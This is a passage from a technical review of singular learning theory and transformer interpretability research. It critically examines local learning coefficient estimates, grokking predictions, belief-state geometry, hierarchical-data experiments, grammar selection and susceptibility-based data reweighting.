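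They then define an effective distribution by keeping the strong modes and choosing, among the distributions built from them, the one closest to the truth. Their main theorem compares the LLC estimates for the true and the effective distributions. Suppose that near w*, replacing one distribution by the other changes the gradient of the loss by less than A and the loss itself by less than B. With enough data and a constant step size, the two estimates then very probably differ by at most about

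nβQA / (γ/(nβ) − C) + 2nβB,

where Q bounds the slope of the loss and C its curvature. The proof runs two walks from the same point with the same noise, one for each distribution. Because the gradients are nearly equal and the restraint pulls both walks towards w*, they stay close together and so record similar losses.

Both assumptions are strong. The bound requires C to be below γ/(nβ), which is 30 at the settings for the large language model. The paper cites an image network with only 270,000 parameters whose largest curvature was about 150, and it reports finding no measurements for large transformers. The condition on the gradient comes close to assuming that the network can't yet learn the weak modes. The paper justifies this condition with the older observation that fine distinctions are hard for networks to learn until they have learned coarse ones. The theorem therefore assumes this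 order of learning and doesn't explain it.

If the assumptions hold, an LLC estimate can miss much of a hierarchy. Suppose each pattern in a text has ten equally common variants, each of those has ten of its own, and so on. If a first-level pattern has probability 0.1, the singular values at the first four levels are about 0.32, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. An estimate that can't detect singular values below 0.02 reflects the first three levels and misses the fourth, however regular the fourth is. The broadest structure of a text can also be hard to detect, because it produces only weak correlations between distant words, as in Cagnetta's grammar. An unchanged LLC is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned nothing about the deeper levels.

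The cut-off depends on nβ. Raising nβ makes the walk more sensitive to small differences in loss, so weaker modes begin to affect the estimate. Chen and Murfet compare nβ to a resolution dial. Their account may also explain why estimates look sensible at points that aren't minima. A half-trained network may be near a minimum of the loss for the modes it has already learned, even though it could still improve on the others. They find this plausible but haven't proved it. They also noticed that modes for long sequences often seem to descend from modes for shorter ones, but left that hierarchy to future work.

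### Predicting when a network will grok

The Bayesian account of grokking would be more useful if the LLC could predict how long a network takes to move from memorising to generalising. Cullen and colleagues found that the LLC's trajectory during training correlated with the severity of grokking across different training settings.

In December 2025, Lakkapragada tested a more specific hypothesis, that the delay between memorising and generalising depends exponentially on the change in free energy. The idea comes from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on energy. He trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, using 40% of all possible sums, and 168 of them grokked. For these, the logarithm of the delay fell as the drop in free energy grew, but the fit was weak. He treats the negative slope as support for the hypothesis, although his formula as written gives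 a positive slope for any positive temperature.

In a second test, Lakkapragada used 60 networks of the kind in which Chen and colleagues had studied polygons. The direction of the trend depended on how he identified the transitions, so he called the result inconclusive. The choice of energy may be part of the problem, since the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which isn't determined by the difference in energy between them. He leaves estimating such barriers to future work.

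The same paper reports that, in networks that compress and reconstruct data, the estimated LLC grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of hidden variables that generated the data. But Lakkapragada widened the networks' narrowest layer at the same rate, which also adds parameters in proportion, so the growth in LLC could come from the model alone.

### Does degeneracy cause the stages?

In the title of their preprint, Hoogland and colleagues wrote that degeneracy "drives" development. In the journal version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced "drives" with "and", and their abstract describes "suggestive evidence" that the two are linked. The weaker wording is right, because none of the experiments changed the degeneracy while keeping everything else the same. They do show that the estimated LLC often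 changes when a transformer's structure changes, and that it can reveal structure nobody was looking for.

In the regression network, a change in structure may have produced the degeneracy, rather than the reverse. While the network's LLC was falling, many of the weights that scale its internal signals went to zero. The output then no longer depended on many other parameters, and the authors conjecture that this explains part of the fall.

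The falling LLC also fits poorly with the Bayesian explanation. The loss was still decreasing in these stages, so the later solution had both a lower loss and a lower LLC. As with grokking, the tradeoff between loss and λ therefore can't explain why the network took 40,000 steps to start moving towards it. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that no current theory accounts for these stages.

Lau and colleagues came a little closer to an intervention by varying how they trained an image classifier. With a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum, the classifier ended with a lower estimated LLC and a higher test accuracy, even though the training loss was close to zero in most cases. This suggests that the training method influences how degenerate the final solution is. But these settings also affect many other things, so the lower LLC may not be why accuracy improved.

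A cleaner test would compare two models that can compute the same functions and learn from the same data but have different coefficients. Saxe's network allows a comparison in which the coefficients are equal. With its hidden layer, the network has λ = 14 and learns in stages. Removing that layer gives a regular model with 28 parameters, so λ is still 14, but the model no longer learns in stages. The learning coefficient of the final solution therefore can't explain the stages in that network. Nobody has made the corresponding comparison for transformers, so we don't know whether the same is true of them.

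## 2024 to 2026: comparing a network's internals with a known generator

Researchers can check whether a network's structure matches the source of its data by writing the generator themselves. They then know the generator's hidden variables and can look for them in a network trained only on its output.

A match between a network's internals and the generator has at least three possible explanations. Good prediction may be impossible without tracking the hidden variables. Several solutions may predict equally well, and the one that resembles the generator may be the simplest. Or gradient descent may reach that solution before the others. Singular learning theory bears mainly on the second explanation, and only if the simplest solution also has the lowest learning coefficient, λ. None of the studies in this section estimated λ, so their evidence on this point is indirect.

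### An ideal observer's beliefs

A hidden Markov process moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random binary digit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle. An observer who knows the rules but starts watching in the middle has to infer the position from the digits.

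At first, all three positions are equally likely. Suppose the observer sees a 0. It was either the fixed 0 or a random digit, and the fixed 0 is twice as likely, so the probability that a 1 comes next in the cycle is 2/3. If the next digit is indeed a 1, the observer knows the position for certain, because a random digit is always followed by a 0. In general, the observer's belief is a row vector η with one probability for each hidden state, and a new symbol x changes it to

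η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

This formula is Bayes' rule. The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

An observer's probabilities for three states add up to 1, so they define a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state. With more states, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional simplex. The points the observer can reach form a pattern that depends on the process. For Mess3, a process with three states and three symbols, the pattern is a fractal.

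Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict strings from Mess3. For each input, they calculated the ideal belief b and recorded the last layer's 64 activations as a vector a. They then used linear regression to find a matrix W and a vector c for which b ≈ Wa + c. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it isn't an effect of the initial weights.

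Mess3 has a weakness as a test. An observer's beliefs about its hidden state are a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities, so a network that represented only those probabilities would pass. In the process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit, different beliefs can give the same next-digit probabilities. After the digits 1, 0, the observer considers a fixed 0 and a fixed 1 equally likely to come next. After 0, 1, the observer knows that a random digit comes next. The next digit is 0 with probability 1/2 in both cases, but the digit after it is 1 with probability 3/4 in the first case and is always 0 in the second.

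For this reason Shai and colleagues also used a process that emits two random digits and then a third digit that shows whether they differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than those between predictions (R² = 0.31). The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers. The paper calls beliefs that give the same next prediction "degeneracies", but these are unrelated to the degeneracy of the loss.

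There is a good argument that optimal prediction requires this information. If two histories lead to different futures, a predictor that treats them alike will eventually predict worse. For recurrent networks, which carry all their memory in one hidden state, the requirement follows from a theorem of Shalizi and Crutchfield. Transformers can access earlier symbols directly, so Shai and colleagues present the requirement as a hypothesis for transformers.

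Even if the argument is right, it concerns what information the network holds, not how the network arranges it. Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solves the three-digit task perfectly, but its activations do not represent the beliefs linearly. A trained transformer with the same architecture and the same perfect predictions would be another point on the same fibre. Optimal prediction therefore can't explain why training leads to the linear arrangement.

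### Longer training and larger models

Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers with about 142,000 parameters on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as in the original study. The error in recovering the beliefs fell along with the prediction loss, and both roughly followed a power law. He then trained one transformer for 100 million steps. Its error in recovering the beliefs began to rise at around 50 million steps and later seemed to level off.

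He suggests that a finite transformer can't represent the ideal beliefs exactly and converges to something close to them. Let γ(n) be the activations after n steps, α their limit and α + δ the activations that would encode the ideal beliefs. If the squared distance to the limit falls as An^(−E), the squared distance to the ideal is

An^(−E) − 2(γ(n) − α)·δ + ‖δ‖².

The first term dominates early in training and produces a power law. By the end, only ‖δ‖² remains, which produces a plateau. In between, the path can pass closer to the ideal than its endpoint is, which produces a dip. This model led Farrugia-Roberts to expect the plateau before it appeared, but a simple version of the model did not fit the measured curve.

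Every training step in this experiment used 64 newly generated sequences, so compute and data grew together. But an alphabet of three symbols allows only 59,049 sequences of length ten, and the network had received more than that number after a thousand steps. Most of the later improvement must therefore come from longer optimisation and more precise estimates of frequencies, and hardly any from unfamiliar sequences. The link between better predictions and better recovery of beliefs is also less surprising for Mess3 than for other processes, because its beliefs are a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities. Farrugia-Roberts points to singular learning theory as a promising way to connect training with data, but he calls his own result a correlation and did not measure degeneracy.

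Larger models show similar patterns without training on the process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models, the largest with nine billion parameters, prompts of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov processes. They had designed 30 of these processes for the study, so those are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols. After that, linear regression on the models' activations recovered the ideal beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. For two of the four families of processes, the activations gave a better estimate of the beliefs than the true next-symbol probabilities did.

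Balcells and colleagues also edited the activations. When, over the last ten symbols, they replaced the pattern for the current belief with the pattern for another belief, the model's output moved towards the prediction that the new belief implies. Inserting a random belief did not produce those predictions. The models therefore seem to use the representation. But a belief includes information about the next symbol, which could explain the effect by itself. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions.

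The network had the same weights for all 40 processes, so the degeneracy of the training loss around those weights was also the same. Degeneracy therefore can't explain why different prompts produce different patterns. At most it could help explain why training on ordinary text produced a network with this ability.

Such patterns are harder to find when the generator is unknown. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that fill out a simplex and found 13 candidates. In three, the position in the simplex predicted significantly more than any single feature did for samples near the corners, and in four it did so for samples in the interior. Levinson calls this preliminary evidence, because features can fill out a simplex without their mixture carrying any information of its own.

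### A tree with adjustable depth

Mess3 has hidden states but no hierarchy. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) generated sequences of 16 symbols from a tree in which each symbol produces a pair of symbols one level down. They could also remove the upper part of the hierarchy. When they removed the most, the 16 symbols depended only on the root, as the symptoms in a naive Bayes model depend only on the disease. When they removed less, correlations remained within blocks of neighbouring symbols.

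If the tree is known, an algorithm called belief propagation calculates the exact probability of any missing symbol by passing messages up and down the branches. Ordinary transformers, which have no such tree built into their design, came close to these exact probabilities. A network trained on data from a reduced hierarchy and tested on data from the full one matched the accuracy of belief propagation on the reduced tree, which is below the best possible for the full data. The architecture was the same throughout, which is good evidence that the data determine which hierarchy a network uses.

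During training on the full tree, the network's predictions first resembled those of the algorithm that uses only short-range correlations, and then those of versions that use more levels. As the amount of data grew, networks trained on Cagnetta's grammar showed the same order. In the trained network, the attention patterns of successive layers matched successive levels of the tree. This may be partly because the researchers gave the network as many layers as the tree has levels.

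Exact prediction on the full tree requires correlations at every level, which explains why the network ends up using them all but not the order in which they appear. The strength of the correlations is the more obvious candidate for explaining that order.

### Hierarchical and flat text

Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, make the stronger claim that hierarchy in the training data is the common cause of three phenomena found in language models. The first is the induction head, which copies a continuation from earlier in the text. The second is the function vector, a pattern of activations that summarises a task from examples in the prompt. Adding it to a run without examples makes the network better at the task. The third is the Hydra effect, in which later parts of a network compensate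 when researchers disable an earlier part.

The small experiment used sequences of 128 tokens, divided into 16 segments. The hierarchical generator chooses one of four global states for the whole sequence. The global state influences which of 16 local states each segment has, and the local state influences the segment's tokens. The flat generator has no such states. The experiment included ten six-layer networks for each generator, trained in pairs that shared a random seed.

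All three effects were close to zero in the networks trained on flat data and clearly present in the others. The average difference within a pair was 1.8 to 4.5 times its standard deviation. Compensation was clear when the researchers disabled single attention heads, but when they disabled whole layers, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

They then trained networks with 17 million parameters on ten billion tokens of hierarchical or flat text. In the hierarchical text, documents consist of sections, paragraphs and sentences, and each sentence has subjects, verbs and objects. In the flat text, each token depends only on the few tokens before it. For comparison, they used training checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters trained on real text.

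| | Flat text | Hierarchical text | OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | none | appear at about 6,000 steps | similar curve, less stable late in training |
| Function vectors | none | grow from about 6,000 steps | not measured |
| Compensation between layers | none | strong, mostly in middle layers | present but weaker |

The network trained on hierarchical text was already good at choosing grammatically valid next tokens at about 4,000 steps. Later, the distances between its middle-layer activations came to match the distances between words in the sentence's parse tree, closely enough to recover about 90% of the tree's branches.

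The formulas Rohweder and colleagues give for the two kinds of text imply large differences between them, although they describe the two as similar in their token distributions and short-range dependencies. In the flat text, the probability of token t after a history h is proportional to 1/(t + 1)^α, and only the exponent α depends on h, so token 0 is always the most likely next token. With a vocabulary of 1,000 and the lowest exponent they allow, its probability is 23%, and higher exponents raise it. In the hierarchical text, each document has its own random ranking of common and rare words, so no subject, verb or object dominates the whole collection.

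Induction heads copy an earlier continuation, which is useless in the flat text because the best guess is always token 0 and nothing beyond the last few tokens carries any information. In the hierarchical text, the beginning of a document shows which words are common in the rest of it. The experiment therefore shows that these mechanisms form when distant context is useful, but not that the context must have nested levels. A better control would keep a separate ranking of words for each document but remove the sentences, paragraphs and sections. The small experiment has a similar problem, because removing the hierarchy also removes the global state that distant segments share. The paper's conclusion that hierarchy is an absolute necessity goes beyond its evidence.

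### Does needing a variable determine how to compute it?

The paper's first theorem shows that a network that predicts nearly optimally must use the global variable. If two contexts point to different global states, and those states imply different next tokens, a network that gives the same prediction for both has a higher loss than necessary, so a network whose loss is close enough to the minimum must distinguish them.

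This is a statement about predictions, so it holds equally for every parameter setting on the fibre. It can't determine which of them training reaches. The paper's second theorem makes the freedom easy to see. If z is the global state and x₁, …, x_m are pieces of the sequence that are independent once z is known, then

log p(z|x) = log p(z) + Σᵢ eᵢ(z, xᵢ) − log p(x),

where eᵢ is the evidence from piece i. So the evidence simply adds up. One attention head could collect all of it, or several heads could each collect a part, or two heads could both collect everything and contribute half each. These networks would make identical predictions, but they would respond differently to the loss of a head. Neither the Hydra effect nor any other particular mechanism follows from the need to know z.

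Rohweder and colleagues add assumptions about the architecture and gradient descent to get from the variable to the mechanisms. One is that the gradients from different pieces of evidence are nearly perpendicular. They conclude from this, in their third theorem, that the Fisher information matrix splits into separate blocks, one for each piece. But the proof bounds only the trace of the cross terms (the sum of their diagonal entries), which can be zero even when the terms are large. Suppose that two pieces contribute the perpendicular gradients (a, 0) and (0, a), where a is 1 or −1 at random. The separate blocks add up to the identity matrix, but the true Fisher matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and therefore no inverse. Splitting the matrix into blocks can thus remove the kind of degeneracy that makes a model singular.

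The fourth theorem, on compensation, assumes that the disabled part's contribution averages about zero once the global state and the other contributions are known. This is an odd assumption about a part meant to estimate the global state, since its average contribution would presumably depend on that state. The theorem also assumes that the readout, the step from activations to the network's answer, curves downwards. Together these assumptions almost amount to the conclusion, because removing a contribution that averages zero from the input of such a function can't lower its output on average.

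Rohweder and colleagues checked the curvature of the readout and the similarity of the gradients in their small networks. The networks trained on flat data had gradients about as dissimilar as those in the other networks, and their curvature was more strongly negative, but they showed no compensation. These properties are therefore not enough to produce compensation.

The measured curvature describes how the answer changes with the activations. It isn't the curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters, and it doesn't give a value for λ. Estimating LLCs in these networks would be worthwhile, because a head whose function other heads can take over should have a low refined LLC.

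### When two grammars fit the same sentences

In the sentence "the dog near the cat sleeps", the verb agrees with both the subject and the nearest noun. A network that sees only sentences of this kind could learn either rule. The rules differ for "the dog near the cats", where agreement with the subject gives "sleeps" and agreement with the nearest noun gives "sleep". Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so good prediction on those data can't explain why a network learns one rather than the other.

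In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2025), Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues trained transformers on five such tasks. Networks trained to predict every token tended to follow the hierarchical rule on new sentences in all five tasks, although their average accuracy was only about 76% in two of them. Networks trained on other objectives, such as producing only the answer, often did not. Differences in training objective may therefore explain some of the mixed results that Cagnetta and colleagues found in earlier research on networks and grammars. In most of the tasks, predicting every token includes predicting input sentences of the kinds that appear in the test, and this may itself require some phrase structure.

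To find out why networks learn the hierarchical rule, Ahuja and colleagues compared four grammars for the agreement task. A context-free grammar builds sentences from phrases and makes the verb agree with the subject. A regular grammar works from left to right and makes the verb agree with the most recent noun. A flat grammar lists every permitted sentence type as a sequence of categories, such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". A one-state grammar lets any category follow any other. They gave each grammar a prior probability, which is lower for grammars with more symbols and rules, and a likelihood, which measures how well the grammar fits the data. The table gives natural logarithms, and the grammar with the highest total is the most probable.

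| Grammar | 120 types: prior | Fit | Total | 12 types: prior | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| Flat | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −51 | −121 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the context-free grammar ranks first because it needs only 38 rules, compared with 63 for the regular grammar. Transformers trained on these data followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly. With only 12 types, the one-state grammar ranks first, and the transformers showed no preference for either agreement rule. The ranking was the same for 49 versions of the prior.

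The correlation that Ahuja and colleagues report consists of agreement on two data sets, with no coefficient. The agreement is loose on the smaller set, where the networks did not prefer the context-free grammar's rule even though that grammar is still about 24 million times as probable as the regular one. The one-state grammar is more probable than both, but the study didn't test whether the networks behaved like it. When an automatic search simplified the grammars, the context-free grammar's lead on the larger set fell from 229 to 67.

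The result also depends on what counts as an observation. Following earlier work on how children learn grammar, the calculation counts each sentence type once, but the transformers trained on 50,000 sentences, about 417 of each type. Counting every sentence would multiply the differences in fit by 417. The regular grammar's advantage in fit over the context-free grammar would grow from 23 to about 9,600, far more than its disadvantage of 252 in the prior, and the flat grammar would score better than both. An ideal Bayesian with this prior and all 50,000 sentences would therefore memorise the list of types, but the transformers did not. Counting types may be the right way to model a preference for abstract rules, but it doesn't determine a network's posterior.

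The prior on grammars also does not correspond to anything measured in the networks. It penalises long written descriptions, but a function with a short description need not have a low λ, as Skalse and Murfet agreed. The study would support a Bayesian explanation based on degeneracy if transformers that follow the hierarchical rule also had lower LLCs than equally accurate ones that follow the linear rule.

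Another of its experiments found competing solutions within a single network. The researchers took a network partway through training on the question-formation task, when it scored about 30% on the hierarchical test, and searched for subsets of its attention heads. One subset scored 100% on this test, while another followed the linear rule and scored 0%, though it still fit the training data perfectly. Both subsets persisted for the rest of training, even as the whole network moved towards the hierarchical rule. Internal model selection describes a shift between separate regions of parameter space, but this network contained both rules at a single point. The subset for the linear rule disappeared only when the researchers added training examples that contradict that rule.

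### Required, simpler or learned first

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, designed an experiment in which the best prediction and the most compact representation conflict. Five hidden processes run in parallel, and each combination of their outputs appears as a single token. The network receives 432 different tokens, with nothing to indicate that they have parts. An observer could track all the combinations of hidden states together, in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track the five processes separately, in two dimensions each and ten in total.

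If the processes are independent, both methods predict perfectly. In the trained transformers, about 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations, and larger networks with room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results. Optimal prediction doesn't require using so few dimensions, so something else must favour it.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, and a random token is misleading about all five processes at once. This links the observer's beliefs about the processes, so tracking each one separately loses accuracy. Even so, the networks first compressed their activations to about ten dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. They later expanded into more dimensions and made better predictions when there was a lot of noise, but stayed near ten when there was little.

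Optimal prediction can't require this early stage, because the networks later move towards a more accurate solution. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards separate parts. However, the dimensionality they report is the number of directions in which activations vary, which isn't an effective dimension in the sense of λ.

Two explanations of the early stage remain. If separate tracking has a higher loss but a lower λ, the Bayesian tradeoff favours it first and the more accurate solution later, as with the pentagon and the hexagon. Alternatively, the links between the processes may produce weaker correlations than the processes themselves, so gradient descent learns the links later. Deep linear networks learn strong patterns before weak ones in this way, even where λ is the same at every stage. If LLC estimates did not rise from before the expansion to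 after it, that could count against the Bayesian explanation. A rise would fit both explanations, because a network that represents more correlations may need more effective parameters whatever caused it to learn them.

The agreement rules are a better place to look for an effect of simplicity. Both rules fit the training data, so predictive accuracy doesn't explain why a network adopts one over the other. The order of learning doesn't seem to explain it either, since earlier work by Murty and colleagues found that transformers generalise hierarchically long after they fit the training data. The remaining explanations are a preference for simplicity and a slow drift of gradient descent among solutions that fit equally well. These could be the same thing if the drift leads towards degenerate solutions, as it does on the cross when the data are noisy.

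## 2025 to 2026: changing the data to test what it builds in a network

A trained network can resemble the source of its data for several reasons, and comparing the two after training rarely shows which one applies. Researchers can instead change the data and see how the network changes. Since 2025 a group at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, has tried to predict the effects of such changes from measurements around the trained weights, and then to use those predictions to choose training data.

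### The response to a small change in the data

Suppose that one mixes a small share h of some other distribution q′, such as legal text, into the training distribution q, so that the data come from (1 − h)q + hq′. This changes the loss, and therefore also the local posterior around the trained weights. Let φ(w) be any quantity that depends on the weights, and ⟨φ⟩_h its average over that posterior. The susceptibility of φ is the rate at which the average changes, divided by the inverse temperature nβ:

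χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩_h/dh, taken at h = 0.

In physics, a material's magnetic susceptibility describes how strongly it magnetises in a weak field. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of this quantity for neural networks.

One can find χ without changing the data. Let ΔL be the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. The posterior contains the factor exp(−nβ(L + hΔL)), and differentiating it with respect to h brings down −nβΔL. The normalising constant also changes, which subtracts the average of ΔL. The result is a covariance over the original posterior:

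χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL) = ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩ − ⟨φΔL⟩.

The random walks that researchers use to estimate the LLC can therefore also predict the response to many different changes in the data.

For φ, Baker and colleagues use the excess loss when only one part of the network varies. The refined LLC of that part is calculated from the same quantity, so they describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. This is only loosely true, because φ still measures the loss on the old data. For example, a single weight w might have loss ½kw² on the old data and a loss that curves twice as steeply on the new data. Without a restraint, the average of ½kw² is then 1/(2nβ(1 + h)), which gives χ = −1/(2(nβ)²). The susceptibility reflects the steeper curvature, but this curvature does not affect the LLC, which is 1/2 for every mixture of the two kinds of data. The model is also regular, so a nonzero susceptibility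 is not evidence of a singularity.

### One attention head and one token

The smallest change to the data gives slightly more weight to one token y after one context x. If ℓ(w) is the network's loss on that token, then ΔL is ℓ − L, up to a constant factor. Averaging the resulting susceptibilities over many tokens of legal text gives the susceptibility to legal text as a whole.

To estimate the value for one attention head, Baker and colleagues run two sets of random walks from the trained weights w*. In the first, only the head's own weights move. In the second, all the weights move. Let e(w) = L(w) − L(w*) be the excess loss and r(w) = ℓ(w) − L(w) the token's loss relative to the average token. The estimate is

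χ̂ = mean₁(e) · mean₂(r) − mean₁(e·r),

where the subscripts show which set of walks each average comes from. The settings were nβ = 30 and γ = 300, with four walks of 100 recorded steps each. The authors name the quality of this sampling as the method's main limitation, and say that the effect of the settings on the result is poorly understood.

They also interpret the sign of each value after subtracting the head's average. If the value is negative, changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less likely, so the head presumably helps to predict it. If the value is positive, such changes tend to make the token more likely, so the head presumably lowers its probability.

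### Pairing patterns in the data with parts of the network

The values for many heads and many tokens form a response matrix, which singular value decomposition splits into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over tokens with a pattern over heads. Suppose one head responds to two kinds of token with strengths 3 and 1, and a second head responds with strengths 1 and 3. The stronger mode has singular value 4 and pairs both kinds of token with both heads. The weaker mode has singular value 2 and pairs the difference between the two kinds of token with the difference between the heads. Structural inference is Baker and colleagues' term for using such modes to discover how a network is organised.

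They applied it to the two-layer transformer with three million parameters in which Hoogland and colleagues had found developmental stages. They took 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen collections of text, standardised the values for each head, and analysed the two layers separately.

The first component accounts for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It is nearly the same for all heads, with positive values for word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets, and negative values for spaces and the beginnings of words. Baker and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network has learned to divide text into words. A less interesting possibility is that the pattern comes from the estimator. Its term mean₂(r) comes from walks in which the whole network moves, so it is the same for every head. A token whose prediction worsens unusually much when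 the whole network is disturbed will therefore get a higher value for every head, and predictions that are easy to make from context have the most room to worsen. This would also explain why, as Wang and Murfet mention, the raw values for repeated sequences are positive even for the induction heads, which help to predict them.

The second component is more specific, although it accounts for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. Its token pattern contrasts word endings with repeated sequences. Its head pattern is positive for all five heads of the induction circuit and negative for the other eleven. The circuit consists of two induction heads, two heads that attend to the previous token and one that attends to the current token. Earlier work had identified these heads, so the result could be checked against a known answer, and it held in four training runs. A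 third component is somewhat connected to closing brackets, but it matches the heads known to handle them less closely.

In the cases Baker and colleagues checked, a token's susceptibility had almost no correlation with the change in its loss when they disabled the head, so susceptibilities are not simply a substitute for disabling heads. The same token can also have different values in different contexts. For one head, the token "to" had positive values in ordinary English and negative ones in the LaTeX command for an arrow.

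None of this explains why training produced the circuit. Once a group of heads predicts repeated sequences, disturbing their weights will affect those predictions, so the second component would look the same even if degeneracy were only a by-product of learning.

### 510 clusters in a small language model

Earlier work had studied a known circuit, but in *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) searched for structure without choosing a circuit in advance. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 collections, in Pythia-14M, an open 14-million-parameter language model. They represented each token as a point with one coordinate per attention head. After removing the component common to all tokens, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups of points with many links to each other and few to points outside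 the group.

They found 510 clusters. One contains the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions, another the words "True" and "False", and another the endings of contractions such as "I'm" and "I've". Some clusters separate different uses of one symbol. Opening brackets before multiple-choice answers are in different clusters from those after function names, and full stops used as decimal points are in different clusters from those that end sentences.

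The explanation offered for these clusters uses Chen and Murfet's modes of the data distribution. A token's susceptibility is, up to a constant,

χ_xy = Σ s(xy) · χ_mode,

where the sum runs over pairs of modes. The coefficient s(xy) measures how much a pair of modes contributes to y following x, and depends only on the data. The response χ_mode depends on the network too. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons therefore have similar susceptibilities. The converse is less certain, because tokens also end up close together if the network doesn't respond to the modes that distinguish them.

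Half of the clusters match features that sparse autoencoders, a different method for finding interpretable directions in a network's activations, had found in a larger model with 70 million parameters. The clusters also remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Both results make it unlikely that the clusters are artefacts of one small network. However, a group of similar tokens is not a hierarchy. Gordon and colleagues found networks of linked clusters for HTML markup and blocks of code, which are nested, but there is no known tree for natural text to compare them with. Their theory also assumes only that a network responds to patterns in its data, so it would predict clusters in a regular model too. Finding clusters therefore doesn't show that degeneracy helped to form them.

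### Reweighting data to build or prevent a circuit

Wang and Murfet turn the calculation around. If dμ = χ·dh gives the change in the network's measured quantities for a small change in the data, then

dh = χ⁺ dμ

gives the smallest change in the data that should produce a desired dμ. Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the response matrix, which inverts each mode separately. In the example with two heads, suppose one wants to raise the first head's response by 1 and lower the second's by 1. That target is the weaker mode, and the formula gives 0.5 more weight to the first kind of token and 0.5 less to the second. They call this method patterning.

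They first applied it to the induction circuit. The second component already pairs the circuit with a pattern of tokens, so using the formula means reweighting the data along that pattern. They scored the tokens in part of the training data by this component and retrained the three-million-parameter transformer with different weights on the tokens that had strongly negative scores, mostly later occurrences of repeated rare sequences. All other tokens had a weight of 1 or an intermediate weight. Following the formula fully would also have meant changing the weight of word endings in the opposite direction, but they did not do this.

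There were four training runs for each setting. The last column comes from one run each.

| Weight on strongly scored tokens | Induction heads | Variance in the second component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost entirely absent | 0.98% |
| 1 (unchanged) | usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | form earlier | 2.88% |
| 4 | form earlier, often three | 2.16% |

The effect is large and in the predicted direction. The network trained without these tokens also had the highest loss on the original data, and its responses to some other patterns changed.

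This result shows that the data has a causal effect, but it is weak evidence about degeneracy. Almost any theory of learning predicts that a network should not develop a circuit for repeated sequences if it gets no reward for predicting them, and that it should develop one sooner if the reward is four times as large. Wang and Murfet's only controls are the unchanged runs. They report no run in which they reweighted random tokens, or tokens chosen by a simple rule for repeated pairs. Without the second comparison, one can't tell whether using the susceptibilities, which took about 500 times as much computation as training the network, led to a better choice of tokens than such a rule would.

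### Choosing between two algorithms

Their second experiment comes closer to testing the theory, because it uses the LLC to choose which of two rules a network will learn. The task, from earlier work by Li and colleagues, is to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 round brackets is correctly nested. The training set has 200,000 sequences, half of them correctly nested and half with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It leaves out sequences such as "())(", which have equal numbers but the wrong order.

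A network can therefore classify every training example correctly with either of two rules. Nested checks the order of the brackets, and Equal-Count only compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network's score on the omitted sequences shows which rule it has learned. The right answer for all of them is "no", so a network using Nested scores close to 1 and one using Equal-Count scores close to 0.

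Wang and Murfet assume that both solutions have zero training loss, so that the Bayesian preference depends only on their LLCs. To favour Nested, one should raise the LLC of Equal-Count and lower that of Nested. If the two solutions' lists of susceptibilities are equally long as vectors, the formula gives each example a weight proportional to χ(Equal-Count) − χ(Nested). (The paper also assumes that the two lists are uncorrelated, but the correlation changes only the overall scale.)

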